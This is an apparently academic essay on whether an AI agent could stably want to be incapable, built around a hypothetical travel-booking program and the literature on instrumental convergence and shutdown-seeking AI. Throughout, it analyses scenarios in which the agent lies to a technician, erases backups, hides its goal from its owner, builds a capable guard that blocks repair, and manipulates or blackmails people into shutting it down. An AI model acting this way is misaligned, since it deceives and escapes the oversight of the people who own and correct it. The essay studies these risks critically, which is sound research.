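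Suppose the travel program gets only one attempt and its owner is likely to interfere. It might use the company's money to rent faster computers, study the backup system, and lie to a technician about why it needs a password. It could do this without disliking anyone. It might even be less careful than a paperclip maker about keeping the owner's trust, because it expects to have no later plans that depend on that trust. Any damage it did would remain after it became incapable, and so would any machines it had set running to stop people from restoring it.

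Making enhancement unpleasant might not prevent this. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of a talk by Omohundro, describes a system that feels nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its own source code. Omohundro suggests that the system would treat the nausea as another problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the computations it couldn't do itself. Losing a point for each capable period is a similar deterrent, and the example shows that an agent may accept ten such losses to improve its chances.

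The danger is much smaller if the agent can easily degrade itself. An agent that can delete its planning files with one command, and can retry immediately if the command fails, has little reason to acquire anything first. A developer who made the files hard to delete to keep the agent useful could therefore give it a reason to become more capable than the developer had intended.

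## Whether the incapable state would last

The proof that the travel program should delete its planning files at once assumed that its owner would not restore them from a backup. It also assumed that we can tell the program apart from other machines, which may be hard if the program builds another machine to keep the owner away.

### Whether the degraded agent still has the goal

A degraded agent that still wanted to be incapable might resist the owner, however clumsily, but it may not want anything. Bostrom allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations. He meant this as a limit on which agents are possible, but it also limits what an agent can turn itself into while keeping its goal.

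An agent that became incapable could probably no longer want to be incapable. The wish is to be something that would do badly at a wide range of tasks even if it had every reason to do well. To want exactly that, an agent needs some idea of itself, of the tasks, and of how it would do at them in other circumstances. A program that can no longer compare two train timetables probably has none of these.

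The program's utility function might still be on the disk, but nothing would read it, so the program would no longer want what the function describes. Armstrong's test for having a goal gives the same result. If a technician tried to reinstall the planning files on 100 degraded copies of the program, in 100 different ways, hardly any copy would stop him except by accident.

The program could leave behind something simpler, such as a short script that deletes any file called "planner". The script would undo several kinds of repair, so it might barely pass Armstrong's test, as the marble in the bowl did. But a technician could defeat it by renaming the file, and it is hard to believe the script wants the program to be incapable.

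Whether the incapable state would last depends largely on where the threshold for low capability is set. If an agent counts as incapable when it can do fewer than 100 of 1,000 varied tasks, it might still be able to do 99 of them, which could include recognising and refusing an offer of an upgrade. Such an agent could want to stay as it is. If the threshold is close to zero, probably no agent below it could have the goal of being incapable, so the goal would be fulfilled only in something that no longer had it.

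This need not bother the agent when it chooses, because it judges the future by the goal it has then. But it casts doubt on the standard answer that only an incapable agent could have the goal for long, since perhaps no agent could.

### Reasons to keep a goal

An agent would normally try to avoid losing a goal, because it is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, when it can act on them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A software agent can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so it may not care whether any one copy survives as long as something with its goal carries on.

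*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strict version of the argument. A system that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts will alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original function.

This is usually right for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, because it would make fewer if it lost that goal. But "never" is too strong for the travel program, which loses no points by deleting its goal along with its planning files if nobody restores it.

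Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject goal-content integrity even for ordinary agents. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They claim that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

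Suppose a man wants to finish a long novel by the end of the year, and on 1 June he can take a pill that will remove the wish. He takes it and never opens the book. On 1 June he still has seven months left, so he hasn't yet failed. From 2 June onwards he no longer wants to read the novel, so he isn't failing at anything he wants. It is therefore hard to name a day on which he failed to pursue a goal he had.

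The obvious reply is that he went wrong on 1 June, when he took the pill even though he wanted to finish the novel and knew the pill would prevent it. Similarly, a woman who wants to see a play on Saturday but tears up her only ticket on Friday makes her mistake on Friday, though she doesn't miss the play until the next day. A defender of the timing problem could answer that on Saturday the woman still wants to see the play, so she fails at a goal she has, whereas the man never does. But choosing means badly seems to be a fault in the choice, whatever the person later wants, and that would make the man irrational when he took the pill.

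The dispute makes little difference to the travel program, which adds up future points using its present utility function. It expects 0 points if it drops the goal and stays capable, so it keeps the goal until it has deleted the files. Southan and colleagues argue about what rationality requires, not about what such a program would do. Their argument matters more for an agent that doesn't always judge the future by its present goals. If they are right, that agent could give up its wish to be incapable and remain highly capable without making a mistake about means, which would end the pairing.

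Neither side has any reason to criticise an agent that loses the goal by degrading itself. The agent chooses the best way to achieve its current goal, and losing that goal does it no harm. Bostrom also accepts that people sometimes willingly change their final goals. His example is someone who doesn't particularly like children when they decide to have one, but expects to value the child for its own sake.

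### Who might restore the agent

A capable program is useful, so someone will often want to restore it. The owner of the travel program paid for it to book trips, so he has a reason to repair it. An automatic backup might restore the files overnight, or someone might buy the old computer and fix the program. Before it degrades itself, the program could guard against some of this by erasing the backups, encrypting the planning files and deleting the key, or persuading the owner to buy a better travel program so that he has no reason to repair this one.

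These preparations take time, during which the program is capable and earns nothing. A small model, with made-up numbers, shows when they are worthwhile. Let h be the chance in each period that someone restores the agent for good, so that it earns no more points. As before, γ is the discount factor, and the agent gets one point for each incapable period. If it degrades itself now, its first incapable period is worth 1. It has a 1 − h chance of still being incapable in the next period, which counts γ times as much, and so on:

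$$1+\gamma(1-h)+\gamma^2(1-h)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

If the agent prepares for k periods and reduces the chance of restoration to h′, everything it earns comes k periods later:

$$\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma(1-h')}$$

Suppose the chance of restoration is 5% per period now, and ten periods of preparation would reduce it to 0.1%. After preparing, the agent would stay incapable for 1,000 periods on average instead of 20. If γ is 0.99, acting now is worth 16.8 points and preparing first is worth 82.3, so the agent prepares first. It would still do so if preparation took 168 periods.

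If γ is 0.8, acting now is worth 4.2 points and preparing for ten periods first is worth only 0.5, because a point that comes ten periods late is worth about a tenth of a point to this agent. It wouldn't prepare for even one period, because the best it could then expect is about 4.0 points. With these chances of restoration, the agent switches from acting at once to preparing for ten periods when γ is a little above 0.94.

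This gives a meaning to "urgent" in Bostrom's example of a mind with an "urgent" desire to be stupid. In the simplest case, urgency made no difference, because waiting could only lose points. When someone may restore the agent, urgency matters if it means impatience. An impatient agent makes itself stupid immediately, but perhaps only briefly, while a patient one waits and then stays stupid for longer. The strength of the desire still makes no difference to which plan the agent chooses.

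The model so far assumes that a restored agent stays capable. But the backup may contain the goal as well as the planning files. The restored program would then want to be incapable, and could delete the files again after a single capable period. Acting now is then worth:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)-\gamma^{2}h}$$

The extra term, γ²h, covers the futures in which someone restores the agent, it spends one period being capable, and it then starts again.

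| Discount factor | After a restoration, the agent | Points from acting now | Points from preparing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | stays capable | 16.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.99 | degrades itself again | 95.3 | 90.3 |
| 0.8 | stays capable | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | degrades itself again | 4.8 | 0.5 |

The patient agent now does better by acting at once. It loses only one period to each restoration, and with a 5% chance of restoration each period, it would still be incapable for about 20 periods in every 21.

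This result holds only if the agent is very confident that it can delete its files again after every restoration. An owner who has repaired the program once may lock the files to prevent this. If each restoration has even a 2% chance of being permanent, preparing first is again better, by 90.2 points to 87.1.

The table also shows when goal-content integrity matters to this agent. If it acts now with γ at 0.99, a goal that survives restoration is worth 78.5 points to it (95.3 minus 16.8). If nobody will ever restore it, the same goal is worth nothing after the deletion. An agent that expects to be restored therefore has a reason to make sure its goal is in the backup, perhaps hidden from the owner, because an owner who understood what had happened would install a copy whose goal was to book trips.

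### Leaving a capable machine in charge

The agent's surest preparation might be to build another machine. The agent wants only itself to be incapable, so its goal doesn't penalize creating a separate machine with unlimited intelligence. That machine could monitor the disk and block every repair, even long after the agent had lost the ability to plan.

In the model, a perfect guard would cut the chance of restoration to zero. If the patient agent could build one in ten periods, it would expect 90.4 points, compared with 82.3 from ordinary preparations. It would still choose the guard if building it took up to nine periods longer. The gain is modest because the ordinary preparations were already good. If they had left a 5% chance of restoration, a guard would be worth far more.

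A guard could have large effects outside the computer it protected. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would still have reason to gather resources from far outside that region, to plan better and build stronger defences. A machine tasked only with keeping a few files off one hard drive might similarly have reason to control the building, the power supply and anyone who could write a travel program.

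The guard may not be a separate agent. To apply the test for ability, suppose the degraded program is given an ordinary goal, such as booking the owner's next trip. If it could pass tasks to the guard, it would probably succeed at this one and most others, so it would have access to nearly all the ability it was supposed to have lost. If the guard ignored every request, the program would still fail, and the guard's ability wouldn't count as the program's own.

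Bostrom suggests that if software agents can swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities, it may be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or abilities. On this view, keeping the same goal is a large part of survival. A guard that shared the agent's goal might then be the same agent, running on a different machine. In that case the agent would still be highly capable and would earn no points.

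Copying the goal into the guard could also fail for a simpler reason. If the goal is "I should be incapable", the guard will take "I" to mean itself, degrade itself, and leave the files unprotected. The agent would have to give the guard a goal that refers to the travel program as a separate system. It could avoid both problems with a plainer goal, such as keeping certain files off a certain disk.

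The low-capability goal can be almost trivial to meet or very dangerous to pursue, depending on what the agent counts as itself. If it counts only the process running on one computer, it can meet the goal by copying all its abilities to another server and deleting the originals. If it counts every copy and every closely related system, it has a reason to track them all down before it degrades itself.

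An agent with the impersonal goal of having no capable agents anywhere couldn't use a capable guard, because it would lose the point in every period the guard existed. Most people can do more than 100 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, so the agent would have to incapacitate everyone else first and itself last. It could leave behind only something incapable to prevent capable agents from appearing again. An agent that wants only to be incapable itself would have no reason to do any of this unless other agents threatened to restore its abilities.

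### Agents that want to be switched off

The closest goal that anyone has worked out in detail is to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems with this as their only final goal. One of its definitions of shutdown is that the system's use of computing power falls below a threshold. That is close to low capability, since a program with almost no computing power can't do much planning.

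A system that could reach its own off switch would press it, so Goldstein and Robinson add what they call an unfriendly environment, which prevents the system from shutting down too early. For example, developers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer the system access in return for useful work. The system would do the work unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and turn itself off. The owner of the travel program could similarly promise to delete its planning files once it had booked 1,000 trips.

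"Shutdown-Seeking AI" argues that giving an AI system the final goal of being shut down has three benefits. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal like human flourishing, because developers can put a button in the training environment and reward the system for pressing it. The goal also works as a tripwire, since a system that develops a dangerous ability uses it to shut itself down. Finally, a system that has shut down can't keep using resources to make sure it succeeded, as one with the goal of making 1,000 paperclips might.

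On this last point, they note that a thinking agent can be certain it still exists, so it can't wrongly believe it has shut down in the sense of ceasing to exist. An agent that wants to be incapable is less protected from mistakes about whether it has succeeded, because once degraded it may judge its own ability poorly. If it still has the goal, it might go on deleting files that had nothing to do with planning, though its incapacity would also limit how elaborate these efforts could be.

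Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson divide this into two worries, that the manipulation would do harm and that people would shut the system down so often that it would be useless. For example, a system whose job is to draw cute animals might draw disturbing pictures instead, because that gets it switched off sooner.

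Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a safe way to fail. The developers would shut the system down, change the environment so that the system no longer gained from bad behavior, and start again with a new version. One change they suggest is a "slow shutdown", in which a misbehaving system keeps just enough computing power to stay on but too little to manipulate anyone. This would deter a system that wants to be fully off, because it would find slow shutdown worse than doing its job. But it would give an agent that wants to be incapable a reason to misbehave, so its developers would have to threaten to keep it capable instead.

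The reply works well when the misbehavior is a disturbing picture. It is less reassuring if the quickest way to get switched off is to do something terrible. People can normally protect themselves from a blackmailing machine by disabling it, which gives the machine a reason not to try blackmail. A machine that demands its own shutdown has no such reason. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible, but a developer needs an environment that works before the first serious failure.

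Someone might also switch the system on again. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. A system that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it was off, especially if it had another goal to return to. They think a system that wanted permanent shutdown would have less reason to do this. The restoration model suggests that this is true only if people are unlikely to revive the system. A patient system that expected to be revived would have a reason to destroy its backups, or to disable the people who might use them.

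Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar case, in which the system fears that a failed attempt would be its last and so thinks of disempowering humanity first. They answer that people might notice and block it, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. The strength of this answer depends on the chances of being caught and of being restored. For the patient agent, preparing was worth 82.3 points and acting at once was worth 16.8. If being caught meant earning nothing, the agent would still prepare unless it put the chance of being caught above about 80%. But if the chance of restoration were only 0.1%, acting at once would be worth 91.0, and the agent would have no reason to take the risk.

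Developers can therefore do some of the agent's preparation themselves. If they destroy every copy of a system when it shuts down, and the system believes that they will, it has no reason to prevent its own revival. It might still have a reason if they plan to start a new version, because it might regard that version as itself. Goldstein and Robinson warn that a system that identified with all its copies or similar versions might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

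They also discuss whether a shutdown-seeking system would create other systems that were dangerous. They expect it to face the same problem as human developers, that its creation might learn the wrong goal, so they expect it to build something safe, perhaps another shutdown-seeker. This may not work for a guard, because one that wanted to be shut down might abandon its post. A guard that reliably stayed could be safe for the agent but dangerous for everyone else, and the agent wouldn't care about that danger unless it led someone to restore its abilities.

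Goldstein and Robinson concede that, before it shuts down, a system of this kind might stop people from removing its goal of shutting down, since it would then be less likely to shut down. This is ordinary goal-content integrity, and it applies equally to the travel program before it deletes its files.

Wanting to be switched off is different from not minding. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a system that places no value on its own continuation and can't treat its existence as something to vary in its plans. Such a system would have no reason to resist shutdown, seek it, or prevent a restart. Soares and colleagues also preferred indifference, but about whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson grant that this avoids manipulation, but think it would be much harder to train, because developers would have to balance the system's ordinary goals exactly against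 the goal of shutting down.

It also matters whether the agent has only one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping with its goals as a whole, so we need to know what else the agent wants, and how much, before we can infer that it will resist shutdown. Likewise, if an agent wants to be off but also wants something else, we can't infer from the first desire alone that it will accept shutdown.

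### What could be left at the end

If the agent gets rid of its capability, it could leave several things behind. The table uses the rule that gives one point for each period in which the agent exists and is incapable.

| What is left | Points per period | Whether anything still has the goal | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incapable agent that wants to be incapable | 1 | Yes | Someone restores it, or it restores itself by mistake |
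| An incapable system with no goals | 1, if it is still the agent | No | Someone restores it |
| A destroyed agent | 0 | No | Someone rebuilds it from a copy |
| An incapable system with a capable guard | 1, if the guard is separate | Perhaps the guard, in a version that refers to the agent | The guard breaks down or someone defeats it |

The pairing is stable in the sense used here only if the agent becomes incapable and still has the goal, because the other outcomes leave no agent that both has the original goal and acts on it. But the original agent was trying to earn points, not to create a stable pairing, and a system with no goals may earn just as many points. The standard argument therefore gives us good reason to expect the agent to lose its capability, but much less reason to expect that an agent wanting low capability will remain.

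The agent would try to keep the goal in two situations. The first is if it expected someone to restore it and wanted its restored self to delete the files again. The second is if an agent survived only as long as its final values did, as Bostrom suggests. Losing the goal would then end the agent, and the system left behind would earn no points because it would no longer be the same agent. Such an agent should stop degrading itself at the lowest capability at which it could still hold the goal.

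Destruction earns nothing under this rule, so the incapable agent has to keep existing to earn points, even if it does nothing useful. *The Veto Variable* makes the general point that an agent whose goal requires some span of continued operation achieves less of it if shut down earlier. Under the other rule, which subtracts a point for each capable period, the agent was indifferent between incapacity and destruction as long as both were permanent. If an incapable agent might be restored, destruction becomes the better option. With γ at 0.99 and a 5% chance per period of being restored for good, an agent that only degraded itself would expect to lose about 83 points, while one that destroyed itself beyond repair would lose none.

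Under the rule that rewards incapacity, a patient agent with a determined owner would probably do best with a capable guard. The degraded program might then stay incapable for as long as the guard lasted, and the guard would have good reason to protect its own intelligence. So an agent that wanted only its own incapacity could leave behind a highly capable machine that doesn't want to become less capable.

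## When an agent could stay capable and keep the goal

The guard keeps its intelligence because it doesn't want to be incapable. An agent that does want to be incapable might also keep its intelligence if one of the assumptions behind the proof is false. The most important assumptions are that the agent values nothing else, that it can change itself, and that every period counts. Without one of them, we might find a highly capable agent that keeps both its capability and the goal, which would be a counterexample to the standard answer. But the agent we find might want something other than low capability, and then it wouldn't answer the question.

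### An agent that also wants something else

Suppose the travel program values its own incapacity but also cares how well its passengers' trips go, and it arranges trips better when it is more capable. Let c be its capability, from 0 for none at all to 1 for the most it could ever reach. Let w, also between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to being incapable. A simple formula for the value of one period, made up for this example, is:

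$$w(1-c)+(1-w)\sqrt{c}$$

The w(1 − c) term falls steadily as the program becomes more capable. The √c term rises quickly at first and then slowly, because most trips are easy to arrange. When c is 0.25, √c is 0.5, so a quarter of full capability does half the good of full capability.

To find the best level, we can compare what a very small increase in c costs with what it brings. The cost is always w per unit of capability. The gain per unit is (1 − w)/(2√c), the slope of the other part of the formula. The gain is larger than the cost when c is small, and it shrinks as c grows, so the program should stop where they are equal:

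$$\frac{1-w}{2\sqrt{c}}=w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\left(\frac{1-w}{2w}\right)^{2}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the best level is 1.

| Weight on incapacity (w) | Best capability (c) | Value at that level | Value at full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.813 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

When w is 0.8, the program gives up almost all of its capability, which largely matches the standard answer's prediction. When w is one third or less, it stays fully capable, so it values incapacity but never acts on that value. When w is 0.35, it gives up about 14% of its capability and then stops, so it acts on the goal and remains highly capable.

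Both programs are counterexamples to the claim that no highly capable agent could keep incapacity as a final goal. They have full access to their own code and would choose the same level of capability again a thousand periods later. How capable each agent remains depends on how strongly it wants to be incapable relative to its other desire, whereas the strength of that wish made no difference when the agent had no other desire.

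A program with w at 0.25 still wants to be incapable, even though it never acts on that wish, because it would act on it in other circumstances. If its passengers stopped travelling for good, for example, it would delete its planning files.

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) contrasts two men. One sees some value in sex but decides that a celibate life would fulfil him more, so he counts giving up sex as a loss, even if a small one. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing by ignoring them. The program is like the first man. By staying capable, it gives up 0.25 points in every period, and it would take them if its passengers didn't suffer.

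The program might still achieve both goals by building another machine to look after the passengers and then degrading itself. With w at 0.25, this would be worthwhile if the other machine could do more than two-thirds as much for the passengers as the program does at full capability. With w at 0.1, the threshold rises to about 89%. The counterexample therefore requires an agent whose work is hard to hand over, as well as a second goal that is never finished.

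The exact numbers also depend on the formula. If every unit of capability helped passengers equally, the program would keep all its capability when w was below a half and give up all of it when w was above a half. If it got credit for incapacity only when c was below 0.1, it would keep all its capability when w was below about 0.41 and drop to just under 0.1 when w was higher. In each version, the program stays highly capable if w is small enough.

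The standard answer may be right about an agent that wants only to be incapable, but it is an error to extend it to every agent that cares about its own incapacity. Bostrom mostly avoids this error by writing about an "urgent desire". Armstrong excludes every goal about the agent's own intelligence, but neither of his reasons applies to the program with w at 0.25. That program would stay at full capability, and if it had started at a capability of 0.1, its concern for its passengers would have led it to improve.

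### An agent with no way to change itself

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can ignore his own brain because nothing in the game affects it. Emmy lives in the real world and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can change herself, and she also has to worry about parts of herself working against her.

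If Emmy and Alexei both wanted to be incapable, Emmy could look for a way to become less capable, but Alexei could play the game for years and stay just as clever. He would seem to keep both his intelligence and his wish indefinitely. But no move in the game would change how clever he is, so the wish would never affect his play. As with AIXI, it is doubtful that he has the goal at all.

A better example is an agent that would degrade itself if it got the chance. Suppose the owner of the travel program keeps its files on a disk the program can't alter, and tells his staff to ignore its requests. The program tries passwords, writes to technicians, and checks every morning whether someone has left the disk unlocked. It clearly wants to be incapable but remains highly capable because its attempts fail.

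This pairing of capability and goal might last a long time, but it seems wrong to call it stable. A stable pairing was defined as one that the agent, acting on its goal, would not itself end. The locked program meets this definition only because its attempts to end the pairing fail. A stricter test is whether the pairing would continue if the agent had the means to end it. The locked program fails this test, while the program that cares enough about its passengers passes because it could delete its files but leaves them alone.

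The locked program therefore shows only that such a pairing can last. It doesn't contradict Bostrom, who was writing about minds that can modify themselves.

It would also be hard to keep a highly capable program locked out. If it had a 0.1% chance per period of finding a way in, it would have a 37% chance of still being locked out after 1,000 periods and less than a 1% chance after 5,000. *Embedded Agency* notes that agents like Emmy have no well-defined channels for input and output, so the owner couldn't list every way the program might affect itself. For example, it might overheat its server, or book trips so badly that the company switched to a cheaper program and wiped the disk.

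The way an agent reasons could also prevent it from changing itself. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that depart from a default action only when they can prove that another action is at least as good. Such an agent has trouble approving even an obviously safe rewrite if its successor will rely on proofs in the same formal system. It would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, and by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

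The obstacle probably wouldn't stop an agent from making itself incapable. It arises because the agent has to trust its successor's reasoning, and a successor that gives one fixed response to everything does no reasoning. In the model, the agent must prove that its successor will do at least as well as the successor's own default, which is trivial if the successor always follows that default. An agent that wanted to be incapable could find it easier to justify becoming very simple than becoming a better reasoner, provided it could show that being simple suited its goal.

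### An agent that can always do it later

Suppose the program can change itself, and its only goal is to be incapable at some time in the future, no matter when. Deleting its files next year would meet that goal as well as deleting them today, so each delay looks harmless. The program might even put off the deletion forever through a line of reasoning called the procrastination paradox, which researchers described in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

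Fallenstein and Soares explain the paradox with an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. In each period, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice in the next period. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. In the next period, I will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later anyway.
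3. I trust my future reasoning, so in either case the button will get pressed.
4. It is therefore fine to do nothing now.

The agent does nothing, faces the same choice in the next period, and reasons the same way. Because this repeats in every period, it never presses the button.

The travel program could reason in the same way about deleting its files. Each day it would conclude that it was going to delete them later, and leave them alone. The mistake is like that of clerks in an endless line who each pass a letter to the next, confident that somebody will answer it, when possibly nobody ever will.

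*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each formal theory in an endless series contains ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound (proves only truths), then all the theories have only "nonstandard" models. These models obey the usual axioms of arithmetic but contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, "the program deletes its files on some day" could be true even though the program doesn't delete them on day 5, day 5 million or any other ordinary day.

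The paradox can also arise for agents that don't use formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares say the informal reasoning behind it requires only that the agent trust its future self enough. They mention that Paul Christiano and others designed a system that used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, but it had almost the same problem.

A program caught in this paradox would stay capable and keep its goal forever, but only because it was wrong about what it would do. The standard argument assumes an agent that correctly predicts the results of its choices. The paradox also involves a different goal, one for which becoming incapable later is just as good as doing so now. An agent that wants to be incapable in every period loses a point each time it waits.

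A program that reasoned correctly could still have difficulty choosing when to delete its files if it gained a little by waiting. Suppose deletion is worth 1 point to it, the first extra day of capability is worth 0.05, the second 0.025, and so on, with the gain halving every day. Deleting the files after one day is then worth 1.05 points, after two days 1.075, and after ten days almost 1.1. Waiting another day is always slightly better, so no day is the best one, and a program that insisted on finding the best day would never delete its files and would get only 0.1 points. It should instead pick a day when there is almost nothing left to gain.

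A deadline removes the paradox. Suppose the program has to delete its files by day 30. On day 30 it can't rely on doing so later, so it deletes them. On day 29 it can correctly predict this and wait. The program might stay capable for a month, but not forever. A small risk can make it act sooner. If there is a 1% chance each day that the owner will permanently lock the files, waiting a day reduces the program's expected score from 1 to 0.99, so it should delete them now.

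Discounting also makes points worth less the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a point that comes 100 days late is worth about 0.37. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting in one of their partial solutions because it limits how much the distant future can matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 periods is worth at most about 0.05 points out of a possible 10. The agent can reason about a limited number of periods and make a small allowance for the rest. It can then approve an endless series of rewrites without relying on a promise that something will happen "eventually".

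Fallenstein and Soares also describe a simpler partial solution, in which each successor uses a weaker theory than the one before. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. They don't find this very satisfactory, and they say a full solution is still an open problem.

However, caring more about the present can cause delay. Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a professor who has spent all week playing the computer game Farmville instead of making an important phone call. He values present pleasure more than future pleasure, so he decides to play now and call later. When the time comes to call, he makes the same decision again.

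Something similar could happen to a program whose goal is to be incapable in every period. Suppose deleting its files today would make it incapable from tomorrow. Each incapable day is worth 1 point, each day it uses its abilities is worth 0.6, and it counts everything after today at half value. If it waits a day, it gains 0.6 points today and loses a point tomorrow that it now counts as 0.5, so it waits. It plans to delete the files tomorrow because it now counts tomorrow's 0.6 points as 0.3 and the incapable day after that as 0.5. But when tomorrow comes, the 0.6 points count in full again, and it puts off the deletion for another day.

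This program has the full low-capability goal and might stay capable indefinitely without making a factual mistake. But if it noticed the pattern and was able to set a timer, it could easily break it by setting one today to delete its files tomorrow.

### Being worse than a rival, not knowing one fact, and following a rule

An agent that wants only to be less capable than a rival can achieve this by improving the rival. It may then have to keep the rival running and replace it if it breaks down, which gives the agent a reason to protect its own capability. Its high capability and its goal would then be stable together, even by the stricter test. But the agent would be satisfied at any level of capability as long as the rival was more capable, so it values its rank rather than low capability itself.

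Two agents that each wanted to be less capable than the other might both end up far more capable than they started, because each could advance its goal by upgrading the other. Either agent could instead degrade itself, and probably would if that were easier.

An agent that doesn't want to know one particular fact can also stay highly capable, though a better reasoner may find the fact harder to avoid. For example, if the travel program doesn't want to know its owner's salary, it may have to avoid his tax return, his bank statements and the price of his house. If the agent could work out the fact from almost anything, avoiding it would mean giving up a lot of knowledge, and the goal would start to resemble a real low-capability goal. An agent that only had to avoid one isolated fact would show nothing about whether a capable agent could stably value its own incapacity.

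A rule against enhancing oneself works differently because it restricts what the agent may do. A woman who promises never to read her sister's diary can keep the promise by leaving the diary closed. If her goal were for nobody ever to read it, she might burn it. Similarly, a program with a rule against upgrading itself would choose the best plan that didn't include an upgrade. The rule would give it no reason to delete any of its files, so a highly capable program could follow the rule and stay highly capable.

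The rule would be less safe if the program treated it as a goal of minimizing self-upgrades over its lifetime. If it expected to break the rule later, it might damage itself now to prevent that. The wording also matters, because a rule against upgrading itself might not stop the program from hiring a technician to upgrade it. Even a carefully worded rule would only keep the program from becoming more capable, so following it wouldn't amount to valuing low capability.

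### Valuing incapacity without acting on it

In the examples so far, an agent that wanted to be incapable had at least some motive to become so. A more radical suggestion is that an agent could sincerely value being incapable without ever trying to become so. For example, a person can admire a hermit's simple mind and still spend her life in a university library.

Watson separates valuing something from desiring it. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and suddenly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, without thinking this would be good in any way. People can also value one thing most and still be moved to do another. According to Watson, this is possible because judgements about what is good and appetites such as hunger are independent sources of motivation.

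Another possible counterexample is an agent that values incapacity above everything else but has such a strong urge to solve puzzles that it never deletes its planning files. It could be highly capable, because weakness about this one goal needn't make it bad at planning in general. The travel program couldn't be weak in this way, so the counterexample would work better for an agent with a more humanlike mind.

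An agent's urge to be incapable would be less likely to last if the agent didn't value it. Watson notes that someone who simply wants to be rid of a desire can satisfy it or eliminate it another way, such as by taking a cold shower. An agent that could edit its own motives might remove the urge and keep its intelligence.

*Free Will* (Watson, 1982) summarises another account, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which gives an important role to desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but want his wish to quit to be what moves him. Similarly, the woman in the library might want to be moved by a desire for a simpler mind, even though she isn't. Watson objects that these higher-order desires are only more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them. The woman's wish therefore wouldn't by itself show that she valued a simpler mind.

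A person might keep such a wish, because she can't easily choose what motivates her. An agent that can rewrite itself could add a strong desire for incapacity to its goals, which would then lead it to degrade itself. If it could make that edit but never did, its other desires were presumably stronger, as with the program that puts its passengers first.

All of these agents have at least some motive to be incapable. On a view Watson defends, an agent couldn't value incapacity without one, because to think something good is also to desire it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith considers the similar claim that someone who judges an action morally right must have some motivating reason to do it, although other reasons may override it. If so, an agent that judged it right to be incapable would have some motive to be incapable, but perhaps never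 enough to make it act.

Smith points out that this claim seems to conflict with two other plausible claims: that moral judgements express beliefs, and that motivating reasons consist partly of desires. If we resolve the conflict by giving up the link between judgement and motivation, an agent could believe that it ought to be incapable without being at all motivated to become so.

Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Suppose a busy program would come to value a simple mind if it had a quiet day to think, but it never gets one. If a quiet day counts as ideal conditions, simplicity could be one of the program's values under this definition, even though it has no effect on what the program does.

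In both suggestions, the agent may have a belief about incapacity, or a disposition to value it under other conditions, but it doesn't have incapacity as a goal. Armstrong's test, whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, is too strict for a goal that other goals outweigh. But such a goal would still affect what the agent did if its other goals were no longer at stake. If an agent had unlimited time, full access to its code and nothing else to do, and its attitude to incapacity still didn't affect its choices, there would be little reason to call that attitude a goal. The travel program could print "I would be better off incapable" on every itinerary without its search routine using that sentence. Even if the sentence were sincere, it would express only an opinion, and the orthogonality thesis is about goals.
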